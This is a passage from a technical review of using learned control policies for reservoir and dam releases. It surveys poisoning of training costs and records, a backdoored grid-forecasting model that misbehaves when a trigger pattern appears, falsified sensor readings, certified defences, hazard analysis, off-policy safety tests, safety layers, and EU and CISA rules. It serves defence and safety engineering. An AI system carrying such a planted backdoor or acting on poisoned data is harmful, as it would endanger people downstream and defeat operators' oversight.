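Huang and Zhu's three-level model appears to be the only published test of falsified costs on a reservoir, and there seems to be no comparable test on a water network. The nearest infrastructure example comes from wireless communications. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses or shrinks the reward of a deep reinforcement learner in a radio network whenever the learner is doing well. The learner then learns to treat helpful actions as harmful.

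Work on buildings and power grids mostly concerns data other than costs. In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) used a digital replica of a laboratory building in Stockholm and found that subtle changes to its stored data considerably worsened a controller designed from that data, though the controller did not use reinforcement learning. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, found that research on smart grids had concentrated on measurements, including the data used by systems that detect faulty readings or stolen electricity.

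Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, attacked the forecasts that operators of local power grids rely on. They trained a forecasting model with a backdoor, so that it works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input, then produces the forecast the attacker wants. The attack disrupted grid operation in three simulated tasks. Reservoir operators also depend on forecasts, so a similar attack could affect a dam even if nobody had tampered with its release policy.

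### False costs in training and false readings in use

False costs during learning change the policy, so the harm continues after the attacker has gone. False sensor readings during use do not change the policy but give it the wrong state, so its decisions are wrong for as long as the readings are. The slipped sensors at Taum Sauk were a fault of this second kind. A backdoor combines the two, because the attacker plants it during training and triggers it during use.

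The separation also breaks down when a controller keeps learning and calculates its cost from sensor readings. In 2019, Huang and Zhu gave the example of a drone that earns rewards for approaching its destination, as measured by satellite positioning.

The most detailed recent grid test falsified the readings a controller received while in use. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a deep Q-learning controller on a standard simulated network of 123 connection points. Every hour, the controller set batteries, transformers and other equipment to keep each voltage within 5 per cent of its nominal value. The attacker knew the policy completely and could shift the voltage readings by up to 10 per cent of that value. Over 50 simulated days, the attack increased the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437.

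A cruder attack caused only 3,000 violations, although it reduced the reward more. As at Soyang, the reward was a poor guide to safety.

Chung and Zhang then retrained the controller with deliberately falsified readings. It had no violations under either attack, and its reward improved slightly on unfalsified data. A controller trained only against the cruder attack still had 257 violations under the stronger one. All of these tests kept to the 10 per cent limit used in training, so they provide little evidence about larger errors. The method also requires unfalsified rewards during training, so it does not protect against false costs.

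| Defence | False costs or records during learning | False readings during use |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the cost from an independent gauge | Helps | Helps if the plant also compares gauges before acting |
| Training methods that tolerate false records | Helps up to a certain share of the data | No help |
| Protected storage of records | Helps with stored data | No help |
| Freezing the policy before use | Blocks later changes to the policy | No help |
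| Training on deliberately false readings | No help | Helps up to the size of error used in training |

### Learning from partly false records

Deleting corrupted records may not fully restore a learner's performance, even when the deletion is perfect. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, corrupted part of several robot datasets and then removed exactly the corrupted records. The learners still did not fully recover, particularly when the dataset was small, because the deletions broke up the sequences of events. Deleting a day in the middle of a flood would leave a similar gap in a dam's records. The team instead trained a network to find and repair the corrupted records, which brought performance close to its level on clean data.

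Such repairs come without guarantees. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) report that even algorithms designed to withstand corrupted data break down when the recorded states are corrupted, or when several parts of the records are corrupted at once. They improved the results by changing the training procedure to favour solutions that still perform well after small changes to the network.

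A certified defence gives a provable lower limit on performance when an attacker has changed up to a stated number of records. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrow their method from privacy research. During training they limit how much any one record can influence the policy and add random noise, so a few changed records can't move the result far. If $J$ is the expected total reward with clean data and $\tilde{J}$ the same with falsified data, one version of their guarantee is

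$$\tilde{J} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\,\delta)$$

Here $b$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how far the permitted number of changes can shift the outcome. If $\delta$ is negligible and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the policy keeps at least 61 per cent of its reward. Changing more records increases $\varepsilon$ and weakens the guarantee.

On the video game Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half of the clean performance with 7.17 per cent of the recorded games falsified, or about 70 of 976. On Breakout, it gave the same guarantee with 2.05 per cent falsified. The noise reduces performance even without an attack. At the strongest setting, one learner's Breakout score fell from 385 to 268, and another's fell from 389 to 103.

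A guarantee of half the average reward would be inadequate for a dam, because a policy could meet it and still flood the town. The same research also certifies single decisions, by showing that the policy would choose the same action despite the false records. A dam owner could use this for the few situations that matter most, such as a full lake with a storm approaching. In Breakout, one learner's decisions withstood changes to about 17 of 3,648 games on average at the strongest noise setting.

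A reservoir has far less data. Thirty years of records contain only thirty flood seasons, and 7 per cent of those is about two. The largest flood may be the most informative event in the archive, but a method that limits the influence of every record also limits the influence of that one. An engineer could add simulated floods to compensate, but would then have to trust the simulator.

### Records that an attacker cannot change

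Protecting the data from the start avoids having to guess which records are false. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that nobody can identify the false records with certainty from the data alone. For example, a log entry of 5 could come from a plant where the gauge shows 5, or from one where the gauge shows 10 and an attacker has halved every entry. The two plants' logs are identical, so a program that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. This is true even if the attacker is known to have altered at most one gauge.

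The proof assumes that nobody knows how the plant behaves. A dam operator does know the water balance and can check whether recorded inflows and releases explain the recorded change in storage, but only if the measurements are independent. At Baba, engineers calculate the inflow from the lake level, so the balance would close even if someone had altered the level.

Shinohara and colleagues also prove that only protected records can support a worst-case guarantee, and that a controller built from the data cannot guarantee a hard limit on a quantity whose records were open to tampering. For a reservoir, the records of lake level and releases should therefore be protected first. Encryption and authentication can protect them from later changes, and a cost recalculated from protected records is protected too. But these measures preserve whatever the gauge reported, so they would not have corrected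 the wrong levels at Taum Sauk.

Their own controller starts with only the protected records, gathers live measurements to reconstruct the doubtful records, and then returns to using all the data. It worked on a simulated pendulum balanced upright. The method assumes a linear system, unfalsified live readings, and enough protected sensors to work out the system's full state. It must also vary its actions during the first stage to gather information. On a dam, that would mean varying the releases, which an operator could do only within narrow limits.

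### Freezing the policy

Reinforcement learning normally goes through training, testing and execution, as Huang and colleagues describe. If engineers freeze the policy after testing, false costs can no longer change it. But freezing does not repair a policy that learned from falsified records, and a frozen policy can still act on a false reading.

Freezing a controller also has a drawback, because the river or the plant may change. At Drayton Valley, predictors that kept learning were more accurate than frozen ones. A dam owner could compromise by collecting new records during the flood season, retraining afterwards on a separate computer, and testing the new version before it replaces the old one. The test should use a simulator and cost formula that the training data cannot alter. Such a test would have revealed the fault in the vehicle example, where the policy stops in the wrong place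 every time.

A backdoored policy is harder to catch this way because it behaves normally until its trigger appears, and ordinary test runs are unlikely to contain the trigger. It could pass every test and still command a dangerous release, which only a limit outside the policy would prevent.

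## Hazard analysis, certification and safety layers

Before a dam owner puts a learned policy in charge of releases, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Analysts can search for ways the policy could cause harm, statisticians can estimate its performance from the records of the controller it would replace, and engineers can add a safety layer, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides its actions. Recent papers develop each of these approaches, mainly on robots and small water tanks. At a dam, deciding whether the policy may delay the release that makes room for a storm would test all three.

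The hypothetical reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres. If it is full, the operator has to start releasing water four days before the three-day storm, at 20 million cubic metres a day, the most the river can safely carry. A learned policy might wait for a firmer forecast. The table shows what happens if it waits and the storm arrives (in millions of cubic metres).

| Days of release before the storm | Storage when the storm begins | Largest daily flow past the town |
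|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 20 |
| 3 | 52 | 24 |
| 2 | 68 | 36 |
| 1 | 84 | 52 |
| 0 | 100 | 59 |

### Finding hazards in advance

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems that people or programs control. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is its practical guide. Fault tree analysis, an older technique, works back from a possible accident to the failures, typically of components, that could cause it. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

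The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part and what feedback they receive. For every control action, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the action is missing, happens at all, comes too early or too late, stops too soon or lasts too long. The analyst then works out why each unsafe action might happen and writes requirements to prevent it. At Taum Sauk, the last pump stopped too late because the sensors read too low. A suitable requirement would have been to compare the sensor readings with the gauge at the power station.

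Pavlovic and Simonovic (2016), in *Automated Control Flaw Generation Procedure*, combined STPA with computer simulation to study the Cheakamus hydroelectric dam in British Columbia. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, worked with staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine the method.

A neural network makes the control diagram hard to draw, because one function turns all the readings into all the commands. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the task into phases. It trains the policy on the whole task, so that the policy learns to balance all its goals, but tests it one phase at a time. Experts can help define the phases, and so can a search for situations in which the network's internal activity is similar.

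They also propose looking for unsafe actions in a simulator by disturbing the sensors, the actuators and the surroundings, for example by blocking up to half of the field of view or delaying the machine's response by up to five steps. They use the results to limit where the policy may operate and to identify changes to its training. After retraining, they repeat the analysis.

Their demonstration uses a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. After 20 million training steps, the team tested its obstacle avoidance with 20 flights per condition.

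| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

Most failures happened because the drone swerved too little or too much. Even in calm air with one tree, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, a hazard the success rate alone would not have shown.

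Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is generous, because one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 per cent. They added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but do not report how the retrained policy performed.

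At the dam, the phases might be ordinary days, the approach of a storm, the flood peak and refilling. The table applies the four questions to the release before the storm.

| Way in which an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The policy keeps the lake full although a large storm is coming |
| It happens when it does harm | The policy releases water into a river that a tributary has already filled |
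| It comes too early or too late | The policy starts two days before the storm instead of four |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The policy closes the gates after two days because one forecast shows a weaker storm |

The analysts could then simulate late forecasts, gauges that read low and gates that open only halfway. They might conclude that the policy must not wait when the lake is full and a large storm is within four days. They might not have thought of this useful rule from the policy's average score.

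The method can't show that the list is complete. *Operational Safety at U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* argues that many dam failures, and perhaps most incidents, come from unusual combinations of fairly common events. Its example is a moderately high inflow when the warning system has failed and some gates are out for maintenance. Testing five disturbances at six strengths each takes 26 test conditions if testers vary one disturbance at a time, but 7,776 if they combine them all. A simulator can run that many, but only with disturbances that somebody has included. At Braskereidfoss, high water, a grid fault and floodgates that stayed shut coincided in one storm. Analysts who had not thought of that combination would not have tested a delayed release against it.

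Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare cases and that it assumes a faithful simulator. Analysts can also miss scenarios in systems without learned policies. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for ordinary STPA, partly so that analysts can check their scenarios for gaps.

### Testing a policy on another policy's records

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a test that a candidate policy trained in a simulator must pass before it replaces the policy in service, called the baseline. Their method, Dejavu, uses only records of the baseline's operation, so the candidate does not control the real system during testing. A policy counts as safe if its expected total discounted cost on the real system is within a set limit.

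The test relies on importance sampling, a way of estimating how one policy would perform from the records of another. It gives more weight to records of actions that the candidate would take more often than the baseline. If $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate, the weight of a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_t$ in states $s_0, \dots, s_t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

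Multiplying each recorded cost by its weight and averaging the results gives the candidate's expected cost. The calculation needs no model of the river.

Suppose the baseline randomly chooses to release water promptly before 80 per cent of storms and wait a day before the other 20 per cent, while the candidate would wait a day before half of all storms. In 100 recorded storms, floods followed two of the 20 delays and none of the 80 prompt releases. Each delay has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the candidate's estimated flood rate is (2 × 2.5)/100, or 5 per cent per storm, compared with 2 per cent for the baseline.

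If the baseline never waits, all 100 records show prompt releases without floods, each with a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The candidate's estimated flood rate is then zero, and it would be zero even if every delay caused a flood. The weight for waiting would be 0.5/0, but it is never calculated because no record contains a delay. One sign of trouble is that the weights average 0.5, the share of the candidate's behaviour that the records cover, when they should average 1. Tangri and Calliess's analysis therefore requires the baseline to have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. A rule curve prescribes a single release for each date and lake level, so its records can't be used to evaluate a candidate that departs from it.

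A low estimate may also be luck, especially with few records. Dejavu deals with this through an imaginary bet that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The test starts with a stake of $K_0 = 1$. It puts the weighted costs on a scale from 0 to 1, on which $m$ is the limit and $Y_n$ the cost in record $n$, and updates the stake after each record:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big)$$

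The size of the bet, $\lambda_n$, depends only on earlier records. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bet makes no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The candidate passes when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which for $\alpha = 0.05$ means growing twentyfold. If the limit is 0.1 and every record has zero cost, the largest bet that Dejavu allows increases the stake by 5.6 per cent per record, so the candidate passes after 56 records.

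Staff can check the stake after every record because the bound on $\alpha$ covers the whole run. With an ordinary test, repeated checking would raise the chance of passing an unsafe policy by luck.

Each new candidate that retraining produces needs its own test. If every test had a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error could reach 100 per cent after twenty tests. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total allowance into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses that test's allowance for the next round of tests. In the experiments the total was 7.5 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that any policy ever put into service exceeds the limit is therefore at most 10 per cent.

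This holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more records to pass. Testing candidates this way improves on trusting a policy's simulated score, since learners can exploit a simulator's errors.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three standard control tasks, with 20 runs of each. The "real" system was a second simulator with less favourable settings. On the icy grid, for example, a move succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the training simulator.

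| Task | Cost limit | Average weight after capping | Records used (million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot with a speed limit | 5 | 0.80 | 9.57 |
| Robot steering around hazard zones | 8 | 0.92 | 8.65 |
| Crossing an icy grid | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Dejavu stayed within its 10 per cent allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test based on baseline records was also safe but hardly improved the policy. A method that learned directly on the "real" system earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. Another method, trained in pessimistic simulators, stayed safe, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its pessimism for each task.

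The third column shows a weakness in Dejavu, which caps each weight at about 2.72 but relies on a proof that assumes no weight exceeds the cap. If some do, the average falls below 1 and the test underestimates the candidate's cost. With an average of 0.80 at every step, the test could miss up to 20 units of cost on the running task, where the limit is 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because weights tend to stay near 1 early in a run, when costs count most, and separate measurements of the deployed policies found few problems. However, the 10 per cent guarantee did not strictly apply on this task.

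A policy is also "safe" here if its average cost is low enough. A cost limit of 5 lets the robot break the speed limit about 5 per cent of the time. A dam's owner could assign a cost of 1 to each year with a flood and 0 to any other year, and set the limit at 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and the same cap on weights, a candidate policy would need at least about 1,600 years of records to pass, even if none of them contained a flood. A plain count of flood-free years would require about 300.

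Long delays are harder to judge than short ones. If the baseline waits with probability 0.2 each day and the candidate with probability 0.5, a two-day delay has a weight of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The cap cuts that to 2.72, so the test would count less than half of the flooding that followed such delays.

Dejavu also assumes that the records are independent, that the system does not change, and that nobody used the test records to train or choose the candidate. The first two assumptions are doubtful for a reservoir, which carries water from one year to the next in a changing climate. Tangri and Calliess leave continuous operation and changing systems to future work. The third assumption would rule out much of a typical dam's archive as test data. At Baba, for example, Campo Carrera and Udias fitted the simulator to 70 per cent of the plant's records, leaving only the rest for testing.

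A dam owner can partly make up for the missing delays by replaying each recorded storm through the water balance with a later release, much as in shadow mode. But this again relies on a model, and neither method covers storms larger than any in the records.

### Keeping the learned controller close to a trusted rule

Some safety layers, called shields, block individual actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that uses a model of the system to calculate the risk of every action in every state, then blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a test on a slippery grid with lava tiles, an agent trained without the shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while an agent with the shield rarely fell in.

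A shield at the dam could use the water balance to determine when releases must start. The storm adds 52 million cubic metres to the lake even at the largest safe release, so the lake must hold no more than 48 million when the storm begins. A full lake takes four days to fall that far, so the shield would require releases to start at least four days before the storm. It would still depend on an accurate forecast and on the properties its designers chose to protect.

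The designers of another layer start from a controller that people already trust. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, control pumps that fill water tanks. They measure risk mainly by the square of the distance between the water level and its normal value, and add it up hour by hour. At every hour $h$, the total risk $R_h$ has to satisfy

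$$R_h \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\text{rule}}$$

where $R_h^{\text{rule}}$ is the total that the trusted rule would have built up under the same demand. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the learned controller may take at most 40 per cent more risk than the rule.

Mixing the two controllers' actions in fixed proportions can't guarantee this, because a bad enough suggestion from the learned controller makes any mixture bad. Checking the total each hour isn't enough either. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the rule's total is 80, so the limit is 120, and the learned controller has used all of it. Its tank now holds 30 cubic metres, while the rule's would hold the normal 40. In the next hour the rule adds no risk, but because the learned controller's tank is already low, it adds $(30-40)^2 = 100$ whatever it does, taking it past the limit.

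Yang and colleagues therefore make the controller keep some of its allowance in reserve. The software tracks what the tank's level would be under the trusted rule, and the reserve grows with the square of the gap between that level and the actual one. If the learned controller suggests an action that would use up the reserve, the safety layer replaces it with a permitted one. The researchers prove that a permitted action always exists and that the limit holds in every hour, however bad the suggestions are.

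The proof assumes that small changes in the level or the pumping have proportionately small effects, and that risk rises along a smooth, bowl-shaped curve as either moves away from its ideal value. Flood damage does not rise this way, because it is zero until the river leaves its banks. The software also needs the true water level and an accurate model of how the tank responds, so a gauge that has slipped out of position would give it the wrong level.

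The team tested the layer in simulation on rooftop tanks in 20 buildings over a year. Each tank held 80 cubic metres, and the demand data came from university residence halls. The table gives the average energy cost and the worst risk ratio, which compares each controller with a benchmark. The trusted rule scored 2.04, so the benchmark was evidently better than the rule. The last column shows results with random noise added to the demand.

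| Controller | Energy cost (US$) | Worst risk ratio | Worst risk ratio with noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted rule | 7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned controller alone | 6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned controller with layer, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned controller with layer, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the layer kept more than half of the learned controller's savings and never broke its limit in the tests. But the limit is relative to the trusted rule, whose worst ratio doubled when demand was noisy, so the layer allowed the learned controller's worst ratio to rise too.

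At the dam, the layer would allow only a very short delay in the drawdown. Suppose risk is the squared distance from a target level, in millions of cubic metres, and the lake under the rule has been 5 million off target on each of the past 100 days. The rule's total risk is then 2,500, and with $\lambda = 0.4$ a policy that has matched the rule so far has 1,000 to spare. With ten days left in the season, Yang and colleagues' formula requires a reserve of at least 35 times the squared gap between the lake's volume under the policy and under the rule. The policy could therefore hold back about 5 million cubic metres, a third of one day's drawdown.

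This is reassuring if the rule starts its release on time. But the layer limits deviations in both directions, so it would also stop a learned policy from releasing much earlier than the rule. A rule curve that doesn't use forecasts would keep the lake at its usual level until the storm arrived, and the layer would keep a better-informed policy close to that curve.

### A safety controller for a policy that is still learning

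In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let a policy learn on the real machine, alongside a second controller that they design from a physical model solely to keep the machine safe. A trigger monitors the machine's state and switches control to the safety controller when the state reaches the edge of an inner region, well inside the true safety limits. The gap between that edge and the limits allows for delays in computing, communication and the machine's response. The learning policy takes over again once the safety controller has brought the state back into the inner region.

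The learner also trains on the safety controller's actions. The closer the machine is to its limits, the more of the training examples come from these interventions, which cover dangerous situations that ordinary operation seldom produces.

Each time it takes over, the safety controller updates its physical model from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new response. Mao and colleagues prove that the controller keeps the machine within its limits and returns it to the inner region. The proof assumes that the model's error stays within a known bound near the current state, and that the calculation finds a response that meets a set of conditions. Because the error may exceed that bound in an unfamiliar environment, the system estimates the error as it runs and adds a correction if the error grows too large.

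The team tested this on a real four-legged robot. A policy trained only in a simulator, even with random delays and friction, could not keep the robot within its safety limits. With the safety controller, the robot stayed within those limits as it learned, even when it was kicked, pushed sideways and had a load of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the learner could keep the robot safe without the controller's help. In a simulated walk over rough, icy ground, the combined system reached its goal in 45 seconds, while the safety controller alone took 56 seconds and used more energy. Robots using four rival methods fell or hit something.

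The robot's safety controller can act within a fraction of a second, and pushing harder on a leg helps immediately. At the dam, the safety controller can open the gates, but it can release only as much water as the river can carry without flooding the town. If the trigger depends only on the lake level, the controller has to act while the lake still has 52 million cubic metres of free space. The learner would then control less than half of the reservoir in the flood season. Operators already keep up to 60 per cent of Folsom Lake empty in winter, so such a buffer would be realistic, but it would leave the learner few decisions to make.

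A trigger that also used the forecast could leave the lake higher in dry spells. It would have to act four days before the storm, so if the forecast gave only two days' warning, the override would come too late. The flow past the town would then reach 36 million, even though the safety controller acted correctly after taking over.

Gates can also fail when the safety controller needs them. Ballard and Lewin's *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets* points out that a single failed component can disable the whole gate system. Gates also have no simple fail-safe position, because they must hold water back at some times and let it through at others. Bureau of Reclamation slides on operational risks include dams clogged with debris, spillway gates damaged by falling rock and a failed limit switch, the device that stops a moving gate at the end of its travel. If the invented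 dam's gates can release only 10 million cubic metres a day, making room for the storm takes 12 days instead of four, so a safety layer that assumed working gates would let the policy wait eight days too long.

### Human operators have no proof either

Nobody has certified that a duty officer will cause no more than one flood in 10,000 years, and thirty years of records are too short to show that either a rule curve or a neural network meets that standard. *Operational Safety at U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* describes a dangerous combination of events that includes an operator failing to open a gate. The operator at Taum Sauk followed instructions and still pumped too long. If a dam's current operation floods a town once in 50 years and a learned policy would do so once in 100, requiring proof of safety only for the policy would expose the town to more floods.

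This is a good reason to compare a learned policy with current practice instead of demanding an absolute proof. Tangri and Calliess already start from the policy in service, and Yang and colleagues measure risk against a trusted rule. But real operation could hardly settle such a comparison. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one flood in 50 years and one in 100 would require observing each policy for about 1,800 years. Replaying the same storms through both policies would need far fewer years of data, but it depends on a model of the dam and on how well the operators' likely decisions can be reconstructed.

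Operators and rule curves also have advantages that a record of past floods does not measure. An engineer can work out from a chart what release a rule curve will require in a storm of any size. A neural network's output may change abruptly between similar storms, so checking a few cases is weaker evidence of how it will behave in others. An operator can act on a phone call from someone at the gate, but a learned policy can't unless its designers have provided an input for that information. Identical software can also make the same mistake at many dams during one storm, whereas different operators make different mistakes.

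A dam owner could keep some of these advantages by setting the release deadline with a simple written rule. The rule would calculate the latest safe day to start from the forecast, the free space in the lake and the number of working gates. The learned policy could choose any earlier day, and it could delay a release before a small storm that the lake has room to hold. The owner would have to calculate the deadline for the largest plausible storm and allow extra time in case the forecast comes late. That would waste some water in years when the storm misses, as flood-control rules already do.

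## What laws and official guidance require

A utility could use a learned release policy as an adviser, which recommends a release for a dispatcher to order or reject, or as a controller, which moves the gates itself. As of December 2026, the rule most likely to delay either use is an old American procedure for changing a dam's release plan. The European Union's AI Act will impose more detailed duties on the software, but not before December 2027, and the main official guidance on AI in control systems is voluntary.

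### When Europe counts a release policy as high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components at a hydropower or drinking-water dam could qualify. A dam used only for flood protection doesn't fit any of these headings, and one like Risevatnet, which serves a fish farm, would be hard to place.

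The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. The amendment excludes software that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor might describe a revenue-maximising controller like the Baba policies as an optimiser, but under this wording it should still count as a safety component if it moves the gates above a town, because a late release could flood the town.

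The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, before the amendment became law, read the category more narrowly. They require a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes tools that only improve efficiency or cut costs. The operator must also be one that a member state has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so two identical dams running the same software could have different duties. A law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), points out that a system is outside the category if an undesignated operator uses it.

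Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. An ungated spillway might take a learned controller out of the high-risk category, which is reasonable if the spillway can carry the flow. But at Taum Sauk, the backup probes sat too high to stop the pumps. Anyone who relies on a backup to avoid the high-risk duties should test it first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion document, states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

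A system that only advises operators is harder to classify. The draft guidelines classify a system by its purpose, regardless of human involvement, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each decision. Yet the examples often depend on whether the software acts. On the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. A tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is also exempt, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage.

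Other examples on the same page classify similar tools differently. An anomaly detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one whose findings a grid operator checks is not. A release adviser could resemble either one, and its mistakes could also do more harm than a false outage warning. If it recommends keeping the lake full four days before a storm, and the dispatcher has no other forecast, the town floods just as it would if the system controlled the releases itself.

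### European duties and their dates

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, must manage its risks throughout its life, train and test it on data of adequate quality, document it, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure. A utility that uses it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it runs. A utility that trains its own policy has both sets of duties.

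Under these rules, the provider of a dam controller assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect the system. Among the stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, the European Union currently involves outside assessors only for biometric ones. Technical standards are supposed to give providers a concrete way to comply, but the EU's standards committee had not yet published them in July 2026, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (*The EU AI Act*, 2026). Once the standards are official, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the duties they cover.

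The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as this one, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A utility's duties depend on when its system enters service.

| System enters service | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| On or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Earlier, at a private operator, with no significant design change afterwards | Never |
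| Earlier, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Earlier, for use by a public authority | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems covers every unit of a design, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. A private hydropower company could install a controller in November 2027 and run it for decades under this exemption. Retraining can change the controller's water releases, but it is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. For new systems, the Act lets providers specify in advance how a system may change through learning, and changes within that plan need no new assessment.

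The only general duty in the Act that already applies to such a utility is to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the amended version doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

The Act also allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A system that only advises operators easily meets this second condition, but one that controls water releases meets it only in part, because nobody can recover water that has gone downstream. Even with the extension, a test would cover one flood season at most.

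### What the security agencies advise

The most specific advice on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre, the FBI, the National Security Agency and partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers, sensors and actuators that run physical equipment. The guidance explicitly covers reinforcement learning and gives the operation of a dam as an example of a system that can harm people.

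Under the guidance's four principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The second principle includes asking whether an established tool would do the job before choosing a more complex one. This question matters for reservoirs because the older search method beat all three learning algorithms in the Nile study.

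When an AI system only gives advice, CISA and its partners suggest feeding its recommendations into the operator's existing process for approving changes. They also prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An advisory system can work this way on a separate computer, but a controller has to send commands to the gates, so its owner must either run it inside the control network or open a path into that network.

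The agencies are more cautious about controllers. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI has control, they recommend safety thresholds and separate sensors that prompt a person to step in. They also recommend a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with set limits that trigger the switch. They advise testing on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems, before the AI is used on the live plant.

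Keeping a person in the loop to approve releases is easier at a dam than at many other plants, because a dispatcher usually has hours to consider them. The agencies also advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors, which matters as much as the approval step. Reverting to conventional control is harder, because operators would have to switch days before a flood.

The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Workers in Braham used those skills to restore the water supply after the 2026 attack. The guidance creates no legal duties for operators.

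### NIST and the functional-safety standards

NIST, the US standards institute, is writing a guide for infrastructure operators to supplement its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A concept note dated 7 April (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*) lists needs the guide should address, including predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, resistance to attack and "graceful degradation", meaning that a system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified the system. A reservoir control policy would need the same check for storms larger than any in its training.

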